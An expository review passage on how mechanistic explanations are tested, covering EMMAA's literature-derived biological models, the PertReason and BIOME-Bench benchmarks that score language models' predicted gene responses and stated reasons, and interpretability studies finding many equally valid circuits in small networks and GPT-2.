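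EMMAA's *ASKE Month 11 Milestone Report* says that looser models generally pass more tests. The earlier *ASKE Month 6 Milestone Report* describes an experiment with a Ras model in which a plain directed graph passed 509 tests, or 58.7%, many more than the detailed rules did. Part of the gain may come from real mechanisms that the rules can't connect because a paper left out a detail. But in an unsigned graph, any path that supports "vemurafenib lowers MAPK1 phosphorylation" also supports "vemurafenib raises MAPK1 phosphorylation."

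The pass ratio can also change for reasons unrelated to biology. EMMAA's *ASKE Month 13 Milestone Report* notes that new statements often make dozens more tests applicable, and that extending a model, or changing how the software assembles it, sometimes moved the ratio by 5% to 25% in a day. Adding a protein to a model may even lower its ratio, because the model is then tested on observations that didn't apply to it before. The ratio alone doesn't show why it changed, but when the Ras model's ratio changed sharply on 26 November 2019, users could list the newly passed tests beside the changes in the statements, which makes it possible to find the cause.

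### Explaining how drugs affect the coronavirus

The largest test of EMMAA used a model of COVID-19. Gyori, Bachman and Kolusheva, in *A self-updating causal model of COVID-19 mechanisms built from the scientific literature*, report that by October 2021 the model had processed about 800,000 publications and contained over 430,000 statements. They collected 165 observations from laboratory screens, such as "Mefloquine inhibits SARS-CoV-2 replication", and added 2,573 that MITRE had compiled on drugs and coronaviruses. The signed graph had a path for 2,262 of the 2,738 observations, or 83%.

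One of these paths runs from toremifene, a breast cancer drug, to the enzyme SMPD1 and from there to the virus. Since toremifene inhibits the virus, one of the two links must be an inhibition and the other an activation. Each link comes with sentences from publications, so a virologist can check whether the papers report that the drug acts on SMPD1 and that SMPD1 affects the virus. The researchers present the path as a hypothesis. To test it, someone could infect cells that lack SMPD1 and add the drug. If toremifene works only through this enzyme, it should not inhibit the virus any further in those cells.

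The MITRE criteria would have required more, including evidence that the path fits the cell type. The two links may come from experiments on different cell types, or from one paper on the virus and another on an unrelated disease.

EMMAA's *ASKE-E Month 9 Milestone Report* describes similar tests of the COVID-19 Disease Map, a model that experts built by hand. One of the three sets of observations consisted of statements that EMMAA had collected by text mining. A test in that set could fail because the map lacks a mechanism or because a program misread the observation.

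### Paths that exist by chance

A model can pass a test because it contains the mechanism, or because it has so many links that a path exists between almost any two molecules. In October 2021 the COVID-19 model had about 37,000 entities, including proteins, drugs and diseases, with nearly 12 statements for each. If every entity acted on 12 others chosen at random, a drug would reach up to 12 entities in one step, 144 in two, 1,728 in three and about 20,700 in four. In five steps it would reach nearly all of them. Links in real networks are spread less evenly, and several statements may link the same pair, but the number of possible paths grows quickly with each step in any large network.

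The sign of the path provides less protection than it seems to. If many routes connect a drug and a virus, some will probably have an odd number of inhibitions and others an even number, so the model could be used to explain a drug that helps the virus just as easily as one that harms it. This is less of a problem for short paths, such as the one through SMPD1, than for long ones.

A better measure would be how much more often a model explains real observations than false ones. Modellers could reverse the sign of each observation and see how many tests the model still passes. They could also shuffle the names in the network, as Bachman and colleagues did for the DepMap correlations. If 83% of the real drug effects had a path and 75% of the reversed ones did too, the 83% would be very weak evidence for the model.

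Contradictory statements make the problem worse. In melanoma cells, for example, mutant BRAF activates the gene MITF through the protein BRN2. In normal pigment cells, which do not make BRN2, ordinary BRAF inhibits MITF. INDRA can keep these two statements apart because it records the mutation. A simple signed graph that merges both forms of BRAF contains both an activating and an inhibiting link to MITF, so it can account for either an increase or a decrease in MITF.

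Even correct links may not form a causal chain. EMMAA's *ASKE-E Month 12 Milestone Report* covers 320 pairs of events that papers mentioned within a few sentences of each other. The programs had read both events correctly in 251 pairs, but only 148 of these were causally connected. In many of the others, a paper reported that A binds B and that B activates C, but the binding was unrelated to the activation. The developers were looking for unconnected pairs, so the true share of connected ones is probably higher. In an earlier search limited to directed interactions in consecutive sentences, nearly all the pairs were connected. However, EMMAA's paths can join links from different papers, without even proximity in the text to suggest a connection.

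### The source of a sentence and the source of a finding

Belief scores measure how accurately programs extract statements from text. Bachman and Gyori checked whether the source sentences supported the statements, not whether the statements were true. That was a reasonable place to start, because they found that misreading accounted for most of the incorrect statements. But an interaction that every program read correctly can score 0.95 and still not happen in cells.

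The number of mentions is also a poor guide to the number of experiments, because papers repeat one another's claims. During 2021, the number of papers that EMMAA's COVID-19 model had processed grew by 56%, but the number of unique causal statements grew by only about 8%. A paper may mention an interaction in its introduction without testing it, and INDRA's formula gives that sentence the same weight as a report of the original experiment.

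DisMech, a knowledge base of disease mechanisms, can record the difference. DisMech's *The Evidence Model* (2026) distinguishes a sentence's provenance (the paper that contains it) from the finding's provenance (the work that established it). Its example is a study of chick embryos whose introduction says that human babies with an underdeveloped chest often die around birth. Someone who cites that sentence would be quoting the paper accurately, but the researchers experimented only on chicks.

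DisMech therefore lets curators label each quotation as the paper's own result, as background or as a review's summary of other work. Three invented sentences show how this would affect a statement in INDRA:

| Sentence | Where it appears | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "In our assay, A phosphorylated B." | Paper 1 | own result |
| "A is known to phosphorylate B." | Introduction of paper 2, citing paper 1 | background |
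| "Studies have shown that A phosphorylates B." | A review, citing paper 1 | review summary |

With Reach's default error rates, the belief in this statement is 0.92, although only 69% of the checked statements with three sentences from Reach were correct. Both figures concern whether Reach extracted the statement correctly from at least one of the sentences. But only one experiment supports the claim, so if its result was wrong, all three sentences are wrong too.

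So far DisMech's curators have labelled very few of their quotations this way. Its other checks are stricter. Software confirms that each reference exists and contains the quotation word for word, which prevents anyone, including an AI system, from inventing evidence. The developers call this citation integrity and say that it is not an appraisal of the evidence. A report on a single patient and a large study of people with a natural mutation both count simply as support.

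They propose to add a description of the experiment behind each quotation. In one of their examples, raising the amount of the protein PCSK9 in liver-derived cells caused the cells to break down more of their LDL receptors, which remove cholesterol from the blood. This shows that extra PCSK9 is sufficient to cause the loss. Showing that the cells need PCSK9 to break down the receptors would take an experiment that removes it. Likewise, in the drug example with kinases B and C, adding extra B and seeing more phosphorylation of E would show that B can act on E, while blocking B would show whether the cells need B to phosphorylate E. Pathway Logic's datums already record much of this information, but human curators have to write them.

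### Language models as readers

Gyori's group has begun to use language models to check whether individual sentences support the statements that reading programs extracted from them. Its *indra-belief-model* does this with the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4, and INDRA's formula then uses only the sentences that pass. This approach was about 84% accurate on a sample of 501 sentences. An earlier, smaller test had suggested an accuracy four or five percentage points higher than larger tests did.

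One of the project's own examples shows how hard it is to separate reading a sentence from reasoning about the experiment it describes. In the example sentence, a "kinase-dead" mutant of the kinase RSK1 was unable to phosphorylate the protein YB-1 at a particular site. A reading program had extracted the claim that RSK1 phosphorylates YB-1 there, and the language model is supposed to reject it because the sentence reports a negative result. That is a correct reading of the sentence, but researchers use a mutant without kinase activity as a control, and the word "however" in the sentence suggests that the normal kinase did phosphorylate YB-1. If so, the experiment supports the extracted claim.

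Language models also have trouble judging how firmly a sentence states a claim. *From Facts to Hypotheses* tested eight models on 1,767 biomedical sentences. The best of them, GPT-OSS-20B, scored 77.3 out of 100 for identifying the relation between two entities, but only 65.3 for judging whether the sentence affirmed it, denied it or left it uncertain. The models were small or already dated, and stronger ones may do better. Even a model that made no such errors would need to look beyond the sentence to find out whether the paper had tested the claim.

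### What has been built on INDRA

Several other tools use INDRA's statements. Gyori Lab's list includes a public database of interactions from all available abstracts and open-access papers, a service that searches for explanations of DepMap correlations, and CLARE, a Slack assistant that answers questions such as "what phosphorylates ELK1?" For a DARPA programme on food security and migration, the group extended the same methods to causal relationships outside biology.

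The INDRA Biomedical Discovery Engine lets researchers analyse their own data against a knowledge graph, INDRA CoGEx, which combines causal statements with other information, such as which tissues express a gene and which cell lines carry a mutation in it. This could help with one weakness of EMMAA's paths, because researchers can check whether the cells in question make all the proteins on a path. But expression alone can't show that the signal takes that route, as the Big Mechanism teams found with the two kinases that act on S6. PertReason, a 2026 benchmark for language models, also uses INDRA's graph.

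## Scoring language models' answers and reasons separately in PertReason

EMMAA finds explanations by searching a graph of published interactions. A language model can instead write out a chain of interactions along with its prediction of an experiment's result. The benchmark PertReason scores the prediction and the chain separately. It followed a series of studies that found models could score well at predicting gene activity without having learned what particular perturbations do.

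### Benchmarks that score only the outcome

A cell copies its active genes into RNA, and the amount of RNA from a gene is the gene's expression. In Perturb-seq, researchers switch off or boost individual genes in many cells and then measure the RNA in each cell. Models trained on such data predict how expression will change after a perturbation that nobody has tried. For example, *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* tested its model on perturbations of genes held out of training and scored it by the average squared error in the predicted expression.

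Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models on cells in which experimenters had increased the expression of two genes at once. All seven had larger errors than a prediction that simply added the two genes' separately measured effects. For single genes absent from the training data, none of the deep-learning models consistently beat the average of all the training perturbations. Three of the models predicted the same expression for most genes whichever gene had been perturbed. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also found that a simple method beat the leading deep-learning models.

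Crude forecasts do well partly because many perturbations have the same side effects. In one large data set, 46% of the perturbed cells were in the G1 stage of the cell cycle, compared with 25% of the untreated cells. A model that learns only that perturbed cells tend to stop dividing will therefore be roughly right for most perturbations. In *Systema*, Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) found that predicting the average of all perturbed cells scored higher than three established models on a common correlation measure, in all ten data sets they examined. The HPN-DREAM forecast that ignored the drug won for much the same reason.

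In some later benchmarks, the larger models do better on certain measures, and the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (2026) describes the question as open.

Language models seemed promising because they can draw on what biologists have written about drugs and genes. In *VCWorld*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe a system that predicts a drug's effects in steps and states a mechanism for each prediction. In *Plausibility Is Not Prediction*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested prompts in this style with questions about whether a given drug changes the expression of a given gene in a melanoma cell line. The true answer was yes for 29.0% of the questions, but with these prompts the small model Mistral-7B answered yes to 92.1% of those it answered. A language model can nearly always produce some explanation that connects a drug to a gene, and it tends to treat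 that explanation as evidence that the gene responds.

Yuan and colleagues also showed that a model can get a high overall score despite this problem. Suppose gene X responds to nine drugs out of ten and gene Y to one out of ten. A model that always rates X as likely to respond and Y as unlikely gets an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 gene-drug pairs, where guessing gives 0.5. When each gene is scored separately, the same model gets 0.5, because it gives every drug the same rating. In the real data, STATE, a recent model that does not use language, scored 0.992 overall and 0.492 gene by gene. The VCWorld-style prompts also stayed near 0.5 gene by gene, including with GPT-5.4 mini.

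Yuan and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 mini which related drugs had changed the same gene and which had not. This raised its gene-by-gene score from 0.492 to 0.556, which is still low. They scored only the answers, so their results can't show whether the stated mechanisms improved too.

### One question, from prompt to score

*PertReason* (Kim, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws its questions from six published data sets covering ten cell types. Each question names a cell type, a perturbation (a drug or genetic change) and a gene, and asks whether the gene's expression goes up, goes down or stays unchanged. The prompt also lists the expression of the relevant genes before the perturbation as low, medium or high. In the default version, it also includes one or more chains of interactions. The model has to return its reasoning, its answer and a list of the interactions it relied on.

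One question asks what the drug alogliptin does to the gene ARHGEF19 in B cells. The prompt rates TGFB1 as medium and the other three genes as low, and it supplies this chain:

- Alogliptin inhibits DPP4.
- DPP4 activates TGFB1.
- TGFB1 activates TP53.
- TP53 regulates ARHGEF19.

The correct answer is "unchanged".

The chains come from OmniPath, a database of signalling interactions. A program starts from the drug's known targets, or from the perturbed gene, and searches for the routes of at most four steps to the gene in the question that have the lowest total penalty. A step has a low penalty if random walks from the starting point often pass through its two genes, and a high one if those genes have low expression in that cell type. Before the program accounts for the random walks, an interaction between two highly expressed genes has a weight close to 1, while one that leads from a nearly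 silent gene to a highly expressed one has a weight of about 0.05. Kim and colleagues did not remove such interactions, because a perturbation may switch on a silent gene. After finding a route, the program raises the penalty on its steps and searches again, keeping up to four routes.

The reference paths, which serve as the correct reasons, depend on the result of the experiment, although the search does not use it. Kim and colleagues first used INDRA's collection of published statements to fill in missing signs, taking the majority view on whether one gene activates or inhibits another. If the gene's expression went up or down, they kept only the paths whose signs multiply to the observed direction. If its expression did not change, they kept only the paths that would lower a gene that is already low or raise one that is already high, because the signal might then have had no visible effect.

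In the alogliptin chain, blocking DPP4 should lower TGFB1 and then TP53. The last step, to ARHGEF19, has no sign, so ARHGEF19 could rise or fall. Its expression is already so low that a further fall would not be detectable, so the path fits "unchanged". But the filter allows a limited number of steps without a sign, and if it allows one here, the same path would also have passed had ARHGEF19 risen or fallen. A path that fits every possible answer can't explain why the true one occurred.

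The rule for unchanged genes also makes some answers easier to guess. It removes every path for an unchanged gene with medium expression, and every scored question has at least one remaining path. So if the prompt lists the expression of the gene in question as medium, the answer must be "up" or "down". A model trained on questions made by the same rule could learn this without learning any biology.

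### Four measures and a fourfold table

Kim and colleagues score the answers by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of "up", "down" and "unchanged" cases that a model gets right. A model that always answers "down" scores one third. They use three measures for the reasons:

- **Edge recall** is the share of the interactions in the reference that the model also listed.
- **Path connectivity** records whether the listed interactions form an unbroken chain from the perturbation to the gene.
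- **Functional similarity** compares the catalogued functions of the genes along the two paths, so a model gets credit for naming related genes.

A reason counts as right if the chain is connected and edge recall is at least 0.5. Crossing this with the answer gives four outcomes, shown here with invented responses to the alogliptin question:

| | Right reason | Wrong reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | "Unchanged", with all four interactions | "Unchanged", with only the first and last interactions, which leaves a gap |
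| **Wrong answer** | "Up", with all four interactions | "Up", with only the first interaction |

PertReasonLM, a model that Kim and colleagues trained on the benchmark, answered the real question correctly and listed all four interactions. When they removed the chain from the prompt, it still answered correctly, but it wrote that TP53 activates ARHGEF19, where the reference has only "regulates". Three of the four interactions matched, for an edge recall of 0.75, so this reason also counts as right. Even without the chain, the prompt helped the model by listing the only names it could use, which were the drug and the four genes on the path. With the drug first and ARHGEF19 last, the other three genes can be ordered in only six ways.

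The 0.5 threshold also allows serious errors. Kim and colleagues reversed the sign of one critical interaction in each of 160 reference paths. Edge recall fell by only 0.214 on average, and connectivity did not change. Most of the altered paths would presumably still count as right reasons, even though reversing one sign normally reverses the predicted direction.

### Results with and without the chains

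The main comparison used Qwen3-4B, an open language model with four billion parameters, and SUMMER, which adds retrieved biological information to the same model's prompts. PertReasonLM also starts from Qwen3-4B. Each figure below is an average over ten sets of test questions, and the last two columns are shares of all answers.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Edge recall | Right answer, wrong reason | Wrong answer, right reason |
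|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chains in the prompt* | | | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.364 | 0.840 | 2.6% | 52.6% |
| SUMMER | 0.397 | 0.818 | 3.8% | 47.5% |
| PertReasonLM, before reinforcement learning | 0.681 | 0.979 | 1.8% | 29.1% |
| PertReasonLM, final | 0.704 | 0.979 | 0.8% | 27.7% |
| *No chains in the prompt* | | | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.343 | 0.135 | 26.9% | 3.2% |
| SUMMER | 0.378 | 0.097 | 34.0% | 0.7% |
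| PertReasonLM, before reinforcement learning | 0.677 | 0.342 | 46.0% | 9.9% |
| PertReasonLM, final | 0.695 | 0.392 | 42.4% | 11.1% |

When the prompt includes the chains, a model can get high edge recall by copying them. Qwen3-4B copied them well but answered little better than chance, so about half of its responses combined a right reason with a wrong answer. Right answers with wrong reasons are rare in this setting, mainly because the prompt supplies the reasons.

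Without the chains, the final PertReasonLM gave a right answer with a wrong reason in 42.4% of cases. If about 70% of its answers were right, as its balanced accuracy suggests, roughly three in five right answers came with a reason that failed the test. Its edge recall was far lower than with the chains, but its balanced accuracy dropped by less than one point. So most of its right answers on these questions don't seem to depend on the path it gives as the reason.

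Kim and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a smaller set of 1,991 questions. Neither is the company's newest model, and neither was trained on the task or had internet access. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with the chains (0.386) than without them (0.405), perhaps because many of the supplied paths did not point to the observed outcome. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.437 with the chains and 0.440 without them. Without the chains, both models had an edge recall of about 0.2.

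The test sets differ in how far they depart from the training data. PertReasonLM's best result, 0.786, came from unfamiliar genetic changes in a cell line it had not seen, which should be one of the hardest tests. But that set has only 361 questions, and the gene was unchanged in only 24 of them. Those 24 make up a third of the balanced accuracy, so each is worth about 1.4 percentage points. The weakest result, 0.537, came from cells in which experimenters had boosted two genes at once. Training had included only single perturbations, and the genetic ones had lowered a gene's activity, so this set differed from the training data in more than one way.

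Of the models that predict expression as numbers, only STATE beat both Qwen3-4B and SUMMER. On the four sets that test single genetic changes, STATE averaged 0.411, SUMMER 0.383 and Qwen3-4B 0.358. GEARS averaged 0.356 and scGPT 0.359.

### What training on reasons changed

Kim and colleagues trained PertReasonLM in stages. It first learned from questions and answers alone, which brought its balanced accuracy to 0.613. It then learned to write out reference paths and fill in hidden signs, which raised it to 0.681. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model generated eight responses to each question, and the reward for each response was weighted 80% on the answer and 20% on matching the reference interactions. This stage raised balanced accuracy to 0.704.

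More training of any kind might have helped, so Kim and colleagues also trained the answers-only model on extra questions and answers until it had seen at least as much data as the model trained on reasons. The model trained on reasons still scored higher on all eight test sets they compared. On unfamiliar drugs in unfamiliar cells, for example, it scored 0.669, while an answers-only model that had seen a similar number of examples scored 0.552.

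This is good evidence that the later training helped with the answers. The model may have learned how signals pass through cells, but it may also have learned the clue about medium expression, because the questions with reference paths follow that rule and the plain questions and answers do not. Kim and colleagues found that PertReasonLM (before reinforcement learning) scored lower on questions without a reference path than on those with one in all eight sets. The drop was 6 to 20 points if the graph connected the perturbation to the gene but no path fitted the outcome, and 1 to 16 points if the search found no path at all. The clue would produce such a drop, but so could the misleading paths in the first group, or simply harder questions. PertReasonLM still beat Qwen3-4B on all of these question sets, so the clue can't account for the whole gain.

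One case shows how hard it is to tell the two explanations apart. The compound IN1451 lowered the expression of the gene LZIC in T cells and myeloid cells, but not in natural killer cells. Qwen3-4B predicted a rise in all three. PertReasonLM got all three right without any chains in the prompt, and explained that LZIC was already too low in natural killer cells to fall any further. That may be the real reason. But LZIC was rated medium in T cells and myeloid cells and low in natural killer cells, so the clue would have ruled out "unchanged" only in the two cell types where LZIC fell.

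### How good are the reference reasons?

A biology expert reviewed 160 randomly chosen reference paths against the literature and judged 58.1% supported, 38.8% uncertain and 3.1% unsupported. The support is thinner for individual steps and for the particular cells:

| What the expert found | Share of 160 paths |
|---|---|
| Support for the first or the last critical interaction | 91.2% |
| Support for both | 51.9% |
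| Support for every required interaction | 26.2% |
| Evidence from the same kind of cell or context | 26.9% |

The third figure may be too low, because the expert checked every interaction in only 100 of the paths. Still, for an explanation to count as plausible, MITRE required a source for every interaction and a path that fitted the cell line, and many of these reference paths might not have met that standard. Of the paths for drugs, 72.5% were supported, compared with 43.8% of the paths for genetic changes.

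A reference can also be sound without being the only right reason. In the example with kinases A to E, suppose the reference is A–B–E and a model answers A–C–E. Its edge recall is zero, even if the cells use C. A reference with several routes causes a different problem. If three separate two-step routes lead to the gene, the reference has six interactions, so a model that gives one correct route recovers only a third of them and fails the test, while a model that lists everything passes. Some of the 42.4% of answers with "wrong" reasons may therefore have had acceptable ones.

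Kim and colleagues also had reasons from several models reviewed by fixed rules, with the models' names concealed, and scored from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (supported). PertReasonLM's reasons scored 0.869, GPT-5.4's 0.769 and Qwen3-4B's 0.569. Deliberately corrupted paths scored 0.047 even though every one formed a coherent chain, so connectivity alone is weak evidence that a reason is sound. Edge recall separated supported from unsupported reasons very well, with an AUROC of 0.971, which gives some support for using it. Functional similarity was slightly negatively correlated with support. GPT-5.4's reasons were mostly supported but its answers were barely better than chance, which fits what Yuan and colleagues found.

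### Reasons taken from papers

Another benchmark, *BIOME-Bench* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025), takes its reference reasons from published studies. A language model extracted mechanisms from the abstracts of papers about 240 pathways in humans, mice and rats. In the first of the benchmark's two tasks, a model receives two molecules, their states and the conditions, and picks the relation between the molecules from a fixed list. In the second, it receives a description of a pathway and a list of molecules that changed, and writes an explanation that connects them.

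The ten models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, chose the right relation in 42% to 55% of cases. They often replaced the vague "regulates" with "activates" or "inhibits", as PertReasonLM did with TP53. Wei and colleagues used another language model, Qwen3-32B, to score the written explanations out of five for factual accuracy, causal reasoning and two other qualities. They also measured coverage, the share of the reference's relations that appear in the explanation.

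The two kinds of score rank the models differently. GPT-5.2 scored 4.58 for causal reasoning but had the lowest coverage, 37%. Qwen3-32B had the highest coverage, 45%, but the lowest causal reasoning score, 3.26. Wei and colleagues put more trust in the judge, which they tested on paraphrased references and on references with altered molecules or relations. The paraphrases averaged 4.89 and the altered versions 2.82. The test shows that the judge can detect departures from the reference, but not how it scores a different explanation that is also correct.

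Two experts collaborating on the project checked 50 of the extracted records against the abstracts and found no errors. Like Bachman and Gyori's checks of INDRA, this tests whether the record matches the text. One of the published examples suggests that errors can still get through. In it, a drug blocks the kinase SGK1 and so interferes with the formation of osteoclasts, the cells that break down bone. SGK1 acts through STAT3 and MYCL to switch on the gene CTSK. The list of observed changes gives MYCL as reduced, as it is with the drug, but CTSK as promoted, which is what MYCL does without the drug. A model that took the list literally would have to explain a rise in CTSK that the drug should prevent.

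In the study behind that example, researchers artificially raised MYCL in cells treated with the drug, and the cells could form osteoclasts again. PertReason's paths lack this kind of evidence, which supports MYCL's place in the chain much more directly than a match between signs does.

### Four tests of a mechanism

Experiments like this are central to a proposal by Li, Aziz and colleagues (2026) in *Toward trustworthy virtual cells*, a review of models that simulate cells. They argue that a biological story attached to a prediction afterwards may sound convincing without any causal evidence behind it. They call an explanation mechanistically faithful if it meets four criteria, which PertReasonLM's explanation of IN1451 in T cells can illustrate. According to that explanation, the compound inhibits MAPK1, so MAPK1 stops activating ETS1, which LZIC depends on.

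| Criterion | What it requires | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention-consistent | Changing the proposed cause has the predicted effect. | Lower ETS1 directly. LZIC should fall. |
| Context-specific | The explanation changes when the relevant cell state does. | Ask about T cells that lack ETS1. The explanation should no longer run through it. |
| Counterfactually stable | Small changes to irrelevant details do not alter the explanation. | Change the rating of an unrelated gene in the prompt. ETS1 should stay. |
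| Externally challengeable | Other kinds of measurement can contradict it. | Use antibodies to check whether ETS1 loses phosphate groups after treatment. |

PertReason comes closest to meeting the second criterion, because it includes questions about the same perturbation and gene in different cells. But a model can still adjust its answer to the gene's starting level without having the right path. The third criterion would be easy to add, since it needs only altered prompts. The first and fourth need laboratory work on the intermediate steps, which neither PertReason nor BIOME-Bench requires for a model's explanation.

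Li and colleagues don't expect every model to meet all four criteria. They would ask for more evidence for a model used to choose a drug target than for one used to fill in missing measurements. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion and perspectives on artificial intelligence biology*, likewise accept that prediction and mechanism may advance separately. Their example is protein structure prediction, which has been very useful even though it may not directly explain how proteins fold.

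Li and colleagues cite one case in which an intervention supported an explanation drawn from a predictive model. The model, ProteinTalks, learned from measurements of proteins in cells under many perturbations. Its developers identified the proteins that most influenced its predictions, which suggested that AKR1C3 was a cause of drug resistance. Researchers then lowered AKR1C3 in cells, and the results supported that role.

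## Competing explanations of small neural networks

PertReason scores the reasons a language model writes down, which may not match the calculation behind its answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the calculation itself. They have an advantage over cell biologists, who have no selective inhibitor for many proteins and can't watch all of a cell's proteins at once. Anyone with a copy of a neural network can read every number inside it, change any of them and run the same input again, so any remaining doubt about an explanation of the network isn't due to lack of access.

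A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights learned in training, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function to produce a number called its activation. To explain a behaviour, researchers usually look for a circuit, a subset of the neurons and connections that reproduces the behaviour, and then say what each part computes. A circuit labelled in this way is a mechanistic model in which the neurons are the parts, the connections are the interactions, and switching off a neuron is a perturbation. Other kinds of model are possible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions work from the 1990s that treated networks that read a sentence step by step as machines moving between a fixed set of states.

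### Two strategies and their tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's tests single out one explanation. They trained very small networks to compute logic gates, which take two inputs, each 0 or 1, and return 0 or 1. AND returns 1 if both inputs are 1, OR if at least one is, and XOR if exactly one is. Like Dunn and colleagues with their gene networks, they could examine every candidate circuit, but unlike Dunn and colleagues, they could be sure that their list of parts was complete.

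In the circuit-first strategy, researchers remove everything outside a candidate circuit and check that the circuit still gives the right answers. They then divide each neuron's range of activations into a part that counts as 0 and a part that counts as 1, and label the neuron with a logic gate. The labels pass if each neuron's value always equals its gate's output for the values of its input neurons.

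In the algorithm-first strategy, researchers start with a formula, such as (*x* OR *y*) AND NOT (*x* AND *y*) for XOR, and search for neurons that carry its intermediate values. To test whether a group of neurons carries "*x* AND *y*", they run the network on the inputs 1 and 0, where this value is 0, and record the group's activations. They then run it on 1 and 1 but overwrite the group's activations with the recorded ones. In the formula, changing "*x* AND *y*" from 1 to 0 while "*x* OR *y*" stays at 1 turns the answer from 0 to 1, so the network's answer should change too. The four possible input combinations give 16 pairs of runs, and a perfect score requires the network and the formula to agree on all 16.

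### Many explanations of one XOR network

The main example was a network with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 valid sets of labels per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total. For the algorithm-first strategy, they tried only two formulas. Both scored perfectly, and there were 159 ways to choose the neurons that could carry their values.

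They list every set of labels for one small circuit, from a second XOR network of the same size. It has two neurons in the first hidden layer, here called P and Q, and two in the second, R and S. The published cut-offs imply that the activations of P and Q fall into three ranges:

| Inputs | Activation of P | Activation of Q |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | above 0.321 | above 0.693 |
| One 0 and one 1 | −0.003 to 0.321 | 0.230 to 0.693 |
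| Both 1 | below −0.003 | below 0.230 |

A gate has only two values, so each label needs a single cut-off. If the cut-off for P is −0.003, P is 1 unless both inputs are 1, which makes it NAND. If the cut-off is 0.321, P is 1 only when both inputs are 0, which makes it NOR. Q is also NAND at one of its two cut-offs and NOR at the other. The circuit has 24 valid sets of labels. In half of them P is NAND and Q is NOR, and in the other half the reverse is true.

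Four of the 24 agree about every neuron except the last. In these, R is 1 when the two inputs are equal and S is 1 when they differ, but the explanations disagree about how the output neuron uses R and S:

| Label of the output neuron | Inputs equal (R = 1, S = 0) | Inputs differ (R = 0, S = 1) | R and S both forced to 1 | R and S both forced to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOT R | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
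| S | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R implies S | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S AND NOT R | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

R and S always have opposite values on real inputs, so the four explanations make identical predictions there. In one, the answer comes through R alone, and in another, it comes through S alone, like the chains A–B–E and A–C–E in the drug example. Researchers could separate them by copying R's activation from a run with equal inputs into a run with unequal inputs, which makes both neurons 1. The labelling test doesn't include this experiment.

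The algorithm-first test includes interventions, but it still allowed several explanations. In this second network, 4 of the 56 formulas tried had a perfect score for at least one choice of neurons. An intervention of this kind tests an explanation only at the neurons where the explanation places a step. If two explanations place the same step in different neurons, researchers test them with different experiments, and both can pass. Evidence for every step therefore does not guarantee that an explanation is the only one.

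The totals overstate the disagreement, because some explanations barely differ. In one of the 24, S computes "P OR Q", and in another it copies P. Since Q is never 1 when P is 0, S has the same value in both. But an explanation in which the output doesn't depend on R does conflict with one in which it doesn't depend on S.

As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. The circuit-first counts are too low, because the search covered only circuits that omitted a good part of the network. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm-first explanation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced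 the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

### Whether uniqueness matters

Méloux and colleagues suggest that having several valid explanations may be acceptable if people only want to predict or control a network. They cite a dispute over experiments that overwrite activations. Makelov and colleagues had warned that such experiments can work by activating normally dormant pathways, which would misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and manipulate the network. That defence is reasonable if the goal is control, but it doesn't show that the network normally works as the explanation describes.

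Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would be enough to establish a unique explanation, and ask why one extra neuron should rule out a completely different explanation. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify leaving any part out. They also accept that a unique explanation may be unattainable. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe different entities but make the same predictions.

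*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), from the same French research unit, argues that even someone who believes a network runs one true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. If the evidence fits several explanations, researchers should report all of them. The paper's example matches one of the cases in the drug example. Suppose A switches on both B and C, and either is enough to switch on E. A circuit with only B reproduces the behaviour, and so do a circuit with only C and a circuit with both. Choosing the smallest would discard the correct circuit, which has both, and could not decide between the other two. Two interventions identify the correct circuit. Forcing B on while A is off switches E on, which rules out the circuit with only C, because that circuit predicts that E stays off. Forcing C on while A is off rules out the circuit with only B in the same way, leaving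 the circuit with both.

In this example the researchers know which interventions to try, but in a large network finding them can be the main difficulty. The title refers to a study in which standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to social situations in a dead salmon. The equivalent check for neural networks is to repeat an analysis on a network with random weights. The paper did this for BERT, an older language model. Simple classifiers could predict from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive, but they were not significantly more accurate at any layer than classifiers trained on randomised copies of the model.

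### Larger language models

Méloux and colleagues acknowledged that their networks were toys, and later studies looked for the same problem in language models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2 on sentences in which, for example, John and Mary go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone. The model should name Mary. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each got every test sentence right with all other connections set to zero. The circuits shared only 96 connections, about twice as many as two random sets of those sizes would. They had penalised the second search for reusing connections, but when they ran 20 searches without the penalty, only 20 connections appeared in every circuit, out of 6,560 that appeared in at least one. They conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many valid ones, though still causally relevant.

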